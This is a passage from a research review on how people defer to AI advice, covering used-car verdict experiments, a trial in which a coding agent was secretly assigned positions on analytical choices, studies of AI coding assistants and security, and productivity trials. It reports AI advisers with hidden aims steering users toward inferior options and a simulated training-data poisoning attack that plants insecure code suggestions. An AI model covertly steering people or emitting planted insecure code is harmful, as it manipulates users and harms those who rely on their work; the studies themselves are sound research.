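### Splitting the advice into its sources

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues tested another kind of case-by-case information. GPT-5.1 used the photographs alone, the specifications alone, and both together to judge whether each asking price was reasonable. All 240 participants saw the combined verdict. Some also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both. Each participant judged 16 cars, and the combined verdict was right on 75% of them.

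| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy | d′ (all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% | 0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

Accuracy rose by five percentage points from the first group to the last, mostly because people followed more advice. If answers are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ is about −0.2 to 0.3, so a modest improvement in discrimination is possible. Even the last group would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting every verdict.

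On cars where the separate verdicts agreed, showing them to participants raised acceptance of right advice from 71% to 80% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. Showing them had almost no effect when they conflicted. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

The AI was equally accurate whether there was agreement or conflict, so people were responding to agreement that didn't predict accuracy. The experiment can't show whether they would learn to use conflict as a warning in a system where it does predict errors, particularly as they never found out which answers were right.

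### Asking a second person

*Beyond AI advice* proposes avoiding the problem by never showing anyone the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge the case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In simulations using the ten datasets, this method was 4.5 points more accurate on average than giving one person the AI's advice.

The same test shows that the gain came mainly from the second person siding with the AI more often, not from better judgment of when it was right. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.43 of people who saw the advice themselves, but c falls from 0.63 to −0.31. The second person has no first answer to defend, and siding with the AI more often helps because the AI was right in 77% of cases. The method needs a second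 person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and it does poorly when people are close to guessing.

### Why the results conflict

Participants could check the advice more easily in the maze experiments than in the used-car experiments, because they could see when a route crossed a wall but had no comparable way to test an explanation of a car's price. Experiments also differ in how much participants can earn by checking. Over-reliance was lower when Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 50 cents for each solved maze than when they paid 1 cent. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could reach just by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. But in the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment did little to bring back "I don't know" answers.

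The AI's accuracy relative to the person's determines whether greater willingness to accept its advice helps. If the disagreements in the 100-case example were reversed, so that the person was right in 30 and the AI in 10, the remedy that raised accuracy from 74% to 78% would instead lower it from 74% to 69%, with the same acceptance rates and the same d′. An explanation that appears to work when the AI is more accurate than the person could therefore do harm when the AI is less accurate.

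The measured effect of an explanation also depends on what the comparison group sees. Bansal and colleagues showed their comparison group the AI's confidence as well as its answer, which left less for an explanation to add than if the group had seen only the answer.

Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same answers by choosing different measures. In the original 100-case example, the remedy raises accuracy by four points but raises the over-reliance rate from 70% to 82%. Mishra and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the final decision is correct. By that definition, the explanations they tested improved appropriate reliance by a significant 2.9 points, but the explanations' effect on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

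RAIR and RSR come closer to separating the two effects, but their sum can fall when people merely become more willing to follow advice. In the example, it drops from 1.20 to 1.17 while d′ stays the same. However, d′ assumes that how convincing advice seems follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong advice. If that is false, a change in willingness can look like a change in discrimination. Researchers should publish the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice alongside d′, with the number of cases behind each, so readers can recalculate the result under other assumptions.

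## Measuring deference when no answer is correct

A researcher has to mark each piece of advice as right or wrong before calculating d′, RAIR or an over-reliance rate, but many decisions have no single correct answer. An analyst may have two sound ways to measure a farm's productivity, and a parent offered a promotion may have good reasons either to take it or to keep more time for the family. In these cases, a researcher can't count corrected mistakes or calculate the best achievable score.

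The switch fraction and the weight of advice can be calculated without a correct answer, but they require the answer each person gave before seeing the advice. People often have no view on a judgment call until they reach it halfway through a job, and asking for one in advance would change how they work. Agreement with the AI is not enough to show deference, because people might have made the same choice without its advice.

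Researchers can solve both problems by flipping a coin to choose which defensible option the AI favours. Suppose 90% of analysts prefer option A and every analyst ignores the AI. Analysts whose AI favours A will agree with it 90% of the time, and those whose AI favours B will agree 10% of the time, so average agreement is 50%. Average agreement reliably above 50% is therefore evidence of influence, however popular either option is.

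### A data analysis with hidden coin flips

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this kind from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which gives advice and also writes and runs code.

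The analysts had data from a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service, which about 40% of members had joined. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% but had not said how to measure productivity. That left four analytical decisions, and Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the options for each. The agreement rates come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, and the last column is calculated from them.

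| Decision | Options | Agreed with the agent | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% | 80 points |
| Comparison | Difference-in-differences, or an adjusted comparison of levels | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% | 62 points |

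(Difference-in-differences compares how much enrolled farms changed over time with how much the others changed. The alternative compares the two groups directly and adjusts for known differences between them.)

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set the option the agent would favour, which the researchers call its lean. A fifth coin flip set its lean on the final recommendation. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise each issue when the analysis reached it and make the best honest case for its side. They prohibited it from inventing data or concealing unwelcome results, and allowed it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned lean.

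### From 86% agreement to an effect of 72 points

Over the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. To find the effect of the lean, let p be the share who chose option A when the agent favoured A, and q the share who chose A when it favoured B. The first group agreed with the agent at a rate of p and the second at a rate of 1 − q. If the groups are the same size,

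agreement = (p + 1 − q) / 2

effect = p − q = 2 × agreement − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

The agent's lean therefore changed the share choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83.

If the agent's lean never pushed an analyst towards the opposite option, 72% is also the share of decisions in which the analyst would have chosen whatever the agent favoured. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice either way. Half of those choices, or 14% of all decisions, matched the coin flip by chance, and 72 + 14 gives the observed 86%. If some analysts did react against the agent, the share of decisions that followed it must have been higher than 72%, but at most 86%.

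The 72 points are the difference in the share choosing A between analysts whose agent favoured A and those whose agent favoured B, so they don't measure how far either agent moved analysts from the choices they would make alone. Suppose 86% choose A when the agent favours A (p) and 14% choose A when it favours B (q). If 60% would choose A unaided, the agent favouring A moves the group by 26 points and the one favouring B moves it by 46. If 50% would choose A unaided, each moves it by 36. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to randomly assign some analysts to work without an agent.

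An agent with no assigned lean would still favor some options, so it could not serve as a neutral substitute for that group. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, an agent without instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, most analysts would probably get advice with the same lean. If they followed it as readily as the participants did, many analyses could agree because they shared an agent, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

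### Opinions changed and opinions never formed

In 38 cases, analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. These percentages are consistent with 12 switches in 20 cases and 1 in 18. With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference (p < 0.001). A coin flip determined whether the agent disagreed, so the difference cannot come from the agent opposing weaker opinions more often.

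In most cases of deference, analysts did not have to give up an opinion. The agent stated its side first on 77% of decisions, and KIberblick reports that many analysts probably had no view yet. On 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A study that asked for a first answer would have missed this behaviour, because analysts would have had to form a view before hearing the agent's.

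Neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI consistently reduced the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). In Iqbal's *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science assessment, and the experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output. The two findings are compatible because such scrutiny catches errors, which a defensible choice of method does not contain. Herdağdelen and colleagues could also have missed a moderate benefit of experience, since they studied only 50 analysts, nearly a third of whom had at most two years of professional experience in analysis.

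### The effect on recommendations

The agent's lean towards a particular final recommendation had a smaller effect. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured ending the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). They also estimate that the lean made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own results, but this estimate is even less certain (p = 0.110).

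By then, however, the agent had already influenced the result that the recommendation depended on. Each analytical choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Suppose one measure of productivity gives a gain of 5% and the other a gain of 1%. If the analyst lets the agent choose the measure, the coin flip determines the conclusion even when the analyst applies the board's rule independently.

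An exploratory analysis supports this explanation. The four analytical leans alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations to expand or end the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The analysis used at most 50 recommendations, so it needs repeating with new participants. It also leaves out analysts who recommended the middle option, a one-year trial.

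The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large to have come from choosing a favorable analysis, but it is a reason to be cautious about the borderline results on recommendations.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so general forgetfulness does not explain why so few mentioned it.

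This means that a manager reading an analyst's written justification would seldom learn that the choice came from the agent. It does not mean that 85% denied the agent's influence. The question asked for reasons, and someone who has heard a good argument for weighting farms equally can give that argument without saying who made it, as scientists do with methods they learned from a textbook.

About 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been partly right, since the agent's direct influence on that last step was uncertain and at most moderate. But the ownership rating did not measure the agent's indirect influence through the earlier choices. Confidence ratings were not a sign of this influence either. On a scale from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (staking their professional reputation), analysts who followed all four leans averaged 71 and the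 others 73.

An analyst who ignored the agent would still match all four leans one time in 16, so researchers cannot use the coin flips to tell which individuals misjudged their own independence. They can instead calculate the lean's effect separately for people who report little influence and people who report a lot. If the two effects are equal, the reports are uninformative about how much people were influenced.

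*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that earlier research showed AI advice can change people's moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent. An inconsistent adviser can give opposite recommendations to two people with the same dilemma, much as the coin flips did.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment on house prices, involving neither AI nor moral advice, in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, anchored on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. Most of the data analysts simply left the agent out rather than denying its influence. In the investment experiments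 by Musso and Kappes, too, people's stated preference for human advisers poorly predicted how far they moved towards an AI's advice.

### Persuaded, or just going along

One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before asking the agent to carry it out. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two important decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation". The analyst may have recognized a better argument or may have been tired and wanted to finish, but the trial would record the same choice either way.

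Analysts who repeat the agent's arguments afterwards weren't necessarily persuaded by them, because a person who went along for convenience still needs something to write when a questionnaire asks for reasons. A better test would be to give analysts a similar dataset a week later without the agent. Those it had persuaded should tend to make the same choices again, while those who only went along should return to their own habits. The test would work best for people who already had a preference before seeing the agent's advice.

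Researchers could also randomize the argument separately from the recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* shows how to write such advice. It has four replies for each of eight everyday dilemmas, combining two possible decisions with two values that could justify either one. For example, one reply might recommend attending a friend's birthday party because being there shows care, and another because reliability is good for one's reputation. If people followed a recommendation equally often whatever its justification, the argument would probably matter little. If some justifications worked much better than others, that would be evidence of persuasion. In the coding trial, the recommendation always came with the agent's best case for it, so the results cannot separate the effect of the argument from that of the recommendation.

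### Whether deferring was unreasonable

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent did not necessarily make the analysis worse. Someone with no preference loses nothing by accepting a competent colleague's suggestion, and it saves time. The agent also seems to have been useful. Of the 50 analysts who used it, 3 made serious errors in method or code, compared with 6 of another 11 who worked without AI, and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But according to 新智元, those 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected their work. The group is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 28% to 79%.

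An agent that writes good code gives its user some reason to trust its views on method. The analysts could not have known that a coin flip had set those views, and Collins's objection to calling such behaviour a bias applies here too. They were also new to the subject, though not to the methods, so they may have had little basis for preferring one measure of farm productivity over another.

The stronger objection to deferring is that it can fail the people who use the analysis. A board that hires an analyst expects the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost to reflect the board's aims, or at least an expert's considered opinion. In this trial, the choice mostly reflected the agent's lean. Analysts could have deferred and still served the board well by reporting that the other measure gave a different answer.

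An experiment can show that deference does harm if the researchers design one option to be better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes such an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated four options for financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones, and between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful. Buying a product that does not exist is clearly a bad choice, but the "best" response to an argument with a close friend depends more on the researchers' judgment.

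### If the agent argued both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues told their agent to favour one option, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. They suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. They tested neither suggestion, and their trial covered only one task with synthetic data.

A follow-up could keep the hidden coin flips and randomly instruct half the agents to argue for the other option as well. If the effect of the lean fell from 72 points to 30, hearing both sides would have made analysts' choices much less dependent on the agent. Even an effect of zero would not prove that analysts were choosing well, because confused analysts picking at random would produce the same result. Researchers would also need to check whether analysts make the same choice when they face the decision again, and whether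 that choice fits the aims they were given.

People may welcome an adviser that argues for an alternative. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values and then chose among three advisers for each dilemma. They most often chose the adviser that appealed to their main value but recommended the option their values seemed to oppose (40% of choices). They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time.

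The researchers suggest that participants wanted alternative perspectives, but they inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values friendship may still intend to skip the party, in which case the supposedly opposing adviser agreed with them. Participants also chose only whom to consult, so the results can't show whether any adviser would have changed their decisions.

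The preference for that adviser disappeared when participants imagined using the same three advisers for new tasks, and many wanted no AI adviser. Participants declined one in 12% of cases when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. Those with stronger values were more likely to refuse consultation and drafting. The strength of people's preferences might also affect how far they follow an agent's lean, and researchers could measure that strength before the task without asking for a first answer to each decision.

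## Programming with AI assistants: effects on code security

Researchers who study code security can count errors again, because a program that lets an attacker read its database is flawed, whereas the data analysts could defend either measure of farm productivity. The researchers still have no first answer to compare with, because programmers, like the analysts, often see the assistant's version before writing their own. An assistant may also make hundreds of suggestions in a session, and a programmer can accept one whole, keep two lines of it, or reject it and type much the same thing. Researchers can see wrong advice only when it leaves a flaw in the finished program.

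To find out whether an assistant causes security flaws, researchers need a randomly assigned group that works without it. Other measures help explain how the flaws arose.

### What researchers can measure

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of suggestions that people accept. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), developers in a trial of the code editor Cursor accepted less than 44% of the code it generated. An assistant can still have a large influence when this share is low, because it can repeat the same suggestion. Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, logged the suggestions that students saw and accepted. One student saw the same memory error in 69 suggestions and accepted five of them, but the finished program contained the error four times.

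Researchers can also measure how much people edit what they accept. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) compared each finished answer with the most similar code the assistant had produced. They found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from that code. People may have repaired bad suggestions, but code they wrote themselves while ignoring the assistant would also differ substantially.

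Sandoval and colleagues matched accepted suggestions to the finished files and traced 36% of the 564 flaws in assisted students' programs to suggestions, some of which the students had modified. Suggestions also supplied 34% of the lines, so they were about as flawed as the code students typed themselves. Tracing shows where the code came from, but a student might have made the same mistake without the assistant. The assistant can also repeat a student's mistake. Among the 24 students whose programs contained one common memory error, the error appeared first in a suggestion for 17 and in the student's own file for 7.

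None of these measures counts good advice that people turn down. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, describe a student who adopted all of a ChatGPT reply except a recommendation in the middle to store passwords securely.

### Two early experiments

Perry and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 to work without it. Most of the 47 were university students. They had two hours for five short tasks, and both groups could search the web. Two raters judged each answer against rules written for the task. The table shows the share of each group that gave a secure answer. The last row is calculated by adding up figures from the paper's breakdown.

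| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The experiment suggests that access to the assistant made code less secure, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's claim of "significantly less secure code" implies. The control group had 14 people, so one person changes its score by 7 percentage points. Over all five tasks, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.28 to 1.02 (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no single task showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The paper bases its claim on separate tests of particular outcomes.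 For example, 12 people with the assistant and one without it left the database open to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the program expects ordinary data.

Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students two weeks to write an 11-function shopping-list program in C. Half of the students saw suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three researchers then reviewed the code together, without knowing who had used the assistant, and marked the security flaws they found.

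The researchers tested whether the rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% higher for students with the assistant than for those without it. The data supported this for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for functions that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06). The measured rate was up to 22% lower with the assistant. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that the assistant caused 10% more security bugs, but 10% was the largest increase the researchers would tolerate, not an increase they measured. A more serious weakness of the study is that only 58 of the 105 students who signed up completed code for analysis. If the assistant affected which students finished, the two groups were no longer comparable.

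### Why the two results seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. In the C experiment, assisted students' code had fewer severe flaws per line but slightly more per compiling function (2.21 against 2.09). It also had more per student, about 15 compared with about 10 in the control group, because assisted students got many more functions to compile. The rate per function is the relevant measure for someone who needs all 11 functions written anyway, while the total may matter more to someone who would otherwise release a smaller program.

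The two teams also defined flaws differently. Perry and colleagues gave each answer a single security rating, based mainly on the security risk built into the task. Sandoval and colleagues counted every instance of a flaw, including each place where the program failed to check for a null pointer. Both groups in the Sandoval study averaged about two severe flaws per function, and a few especially dangerous mistakes would hardly change that average.

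The choice of task also matters. Perry and colleagues found no clear harm on their C task, so the two experiments do not conflict on C. In that task, the assistant often produced JavaScript instead of C, and no participant copied its output directly.

Experience and web access explain less of the difference between the two experiments' results, because both recruited mainly students and both let the control group search the web. Each therefore measured the effect of adding AI to ordinary search. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant looked things up less. If so, some of the harm came from not reading documentation rather than from the assistant's suggestions. Participants given two hours would also have had less time for checking than those given two weeks.

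### Trials with newer assistants

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each completed two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running on GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages. Copilot raised the number of working Gmail programs from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22, but no program for either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

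Mousavi and colleagues also compared individual flaws, because a verdict of secure or insecure cannot reveal a difference between groups if everyone fails. The frequency of these flaws barely differed. For example, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it failed to rule out outdated encryption standards. Mousavi and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with 25 participants, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), as finding a security benefit only on more complex problems.

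Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, randomly assigned developers, including freelancers, to build a small web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. They gave each program one point for each of five common security flaws it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but this does not rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the paid version's benefit over no AI, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about zero to 0.9 points.

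The total score also doesn't show how results varied by type of flaw. Without AI, 40% of developers stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% in the two Gemini groups. SQL injection flaws appeared in 21% of programs without AI, 7% with free Gemini and 14% with paid Gemini. Perry and colleagues found the reverse with Codex. More than 90% of programs in every group were open to forged requests from other websites.

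In these trials, as in the C experiment, the researchers assessed security only in code that worked or nearly worked. If AI helps weaker programmers finish, their code is assessed in the AI group, while the unfinished code of similar programmers in the control group is excluded. This can make AI look worse for security than it is. Jost and colleagues also excluded 30 of 189 participants after assignment for breaking the rules on AI use, 7 from the control group and 23 from the Gemini groups. Analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to would have preserved the randomization.

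Yardim and colleagues varied participants' instructions rather than their access to AI. They asked 80 freelancers to write the registration step for a website and randomly assigned each one to be told to use AI, to store passwords securely, to do both, or to do neither. Asking for security significantly improved password storage, and also telling people to use AI did not weaken this effect. People who used AI while focusing on security also scored higher than people who did not use it, but this comparison is less reliable because participants partly chose for themselves whether to use AI.

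A smaller laboratory study shows how users can make an assistant's advice worse. ChatGPT recommended a secure password library to two students. One did not want to use an external library and the other could not import it, so both asked for an alternative and received a weaker method. A researcher who saw only the finished code might blame the assistant for a flaw that came from the student's request.

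### Insecure suggestions planted on purpose

Researchers who plant an insecure suggestion know which flaw to look for. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) simulated an attack that adds insecure examples to a model's training data. Thirty professional developers completed three tasks using either a chat-style code generator, a tool that completes code as they type, or no tool. Depending on the task, 70% to 90% of those with the generator accepted the planted code. Their programs were vulnerable in 70% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% to 80% for the completion tool. These percentages are rough because each group had about ten people, but they leave little doubt that experienced developers will often accept insecure code if it works.

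Warning people about insecure AI suggestions helps only some of them. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), freelancers used a ChatGPT-like assistant that suggested protecting passwords with MD5, an obsolete method. Of those warned, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion, mistakenly believing it was secure. The study had 76 participants in four conditions, so the 32% is probably 6 of 19 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 54%.

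### Confidence and audited security

Researchers usually measure confidence by asking participants how strongly they agree that they solved the task securely, then comparing the ratings with an expert audit. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with the AI assistant rated their answers as more secure on all five tasks, but their answers were less secure on four of them. Some of the more striking comparisons are based on very few people. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the raters classed only two of the control group's answers as insecure.

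Higher trust in the assistant was also associated with less secure code. On the file-access task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in its security at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for the four people with secure answers. Trust may have led people to accept insecure code, or people who already knew the hazard may have noticed that the assistant missed it and trusted it less.

Mousavi and colleagues found that developers acknowledged a lack of security after only 3 of 44 tasks with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it. Developers were overconfident in both conditions, but it is uncertain whether Copilot made this worse, because chance could explain the difference. Some developers may have judged whether their code was secure enough for the exercise, while the audit required every protection on a list. Asking developers for the probability that an expert would find a particular flaw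 would give a fairer comparison, because researchers could check whether flaws rated 20% likely turned up about 20% of the time.

### What carries over to current assistants

Benchmarks of AI-written code are easier to update than human trials, but they measure the AI alone. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) tested two coding agents by having each build 100 web applications twice, with and without a fixed set of security instructions, and scanning all 400 with the same software. This design can show how the instructions affect the agents, but not whether a developer would include such instructions or notice the agents' mistakes.

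Many developers would not ask an assistant about security. Mousavi and colleagues told their 44 participants that the study would assess security, yet only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 saved chats. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the missing checks on the server's name, but did not address several missing protections in the Gmail programs. Developers gain little from an assistant's ability to find flaws unless they request a review or the tool runs one by default.

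The flaw rates from the Codex experiments should not be applied to current models, which write most of the code at some companies and find flaws in existing software. The Gemini results suggest that the effect on some common flaws has reversed. If current assistants write more secure code than their users, confidence that was misplaced in 2022 may now be justified. The tendency to put working code ahead of security probably applies better to current models, since it appeared in Yardim and colleagues' studies with several tools.

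Agents change what developers decide, because a developer can accept a whole application without reading it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) calls human studies of such work "emerging but sparse", and none of the security trials above tested developers who hand a whole program to an agent. Acceptance rates and edit distances would reveal little about reliance in that setting. Researchers would need to record what developers inspect and which tests they request, then compare developers with an agent, developers alone and the agent alone on the same specifications. They could also randomize whether the agent reviews its own code. Any planted flaws should be ones that this review tends to miss, because developers would still have to catch those.

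## Programming with AI assistants: felt and measured productivity

Developers decide whether to use an assistant before they can accept or reject its code, and they probably base that decision mostly on how helpful the assistant seems. A developer who wrongly believes that an assistant saves time will give it work they could have done faster alone, which is over-reliance by Ibrahim and colleagues' broader definition. Unlike most advice experiments, a productivity trial can detect this kind of over-reliance if developers choose when to use AI and the researcher compares the time they think they saved with the time they took.

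### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

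Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers submitted the finished code for review and reported how long they had worked on it, including time spent on any changes the reviewer asked for. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

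The table converts the results into minutes for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. The experts were 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists who forecast the trial's result.

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

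Developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and later believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

The 19% is an adjusted figure. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the raw averages differ by 34%. By chance, the coin flips had allowed AI on slightly harder tasks, judging by how long developers expected them to take without it. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is

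log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, so a slowdown of 19% corresponds to a b of about 0.17. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts. The correlations between forecast and actual times were about 0.6, so developers could predict to some extent which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

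The developers also reported the "measured" times themselves, though screen recordings provided a check. Reporting how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions, particularly when nobody does the same task twice.

### Explaining the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was that developers were too optimistic about AI. They were free to ignore it, but they used it on about 84% of the AI-allowed tasks in the recordings the researchers labelled. The other four were that the developers already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its code was often unreliable. Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it.

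Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including unfamiliar software. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. Forbidden AI use was also rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. Evidence on the remaining ten explanations was mixed or missing. With only 16 developers, comparisons between subgroups are weak, and the researchers call this part of their analysis speculative.

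One unresolved explanation is that developers traded speed for ease, since some said that working with AI took less effort. A developer might reasonably prefer 120 easy minutes to 100 tiring ones. That would make using AI more sensible, but the developers' estimates of time saved would still be wrong.

Ease may also help explain why the work felt faster. In the survey in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 84% of developers said AI had improved their productivity, and those who reported more "flow", or absorption in their work, also reported larger improvements (correlation 0.49). An earlier study summarised in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) found that the share of suggestions developers accept is a better predictor of how productive they feel than other usage measures are. Neither flow nor acceptance measures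 time saved.

People can also underestimate the benefit. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type, participants finished 56% faster but estimated their productivity gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Researchers therefore cannot correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism.

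### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its design. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

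Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but a larger problem is that the data leave out some developers and tasks. METR (2026) reports that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

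To see how this biases the result, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes the work 5% slower on seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that the developer submits | 14 | 14.7 | 5% more time |
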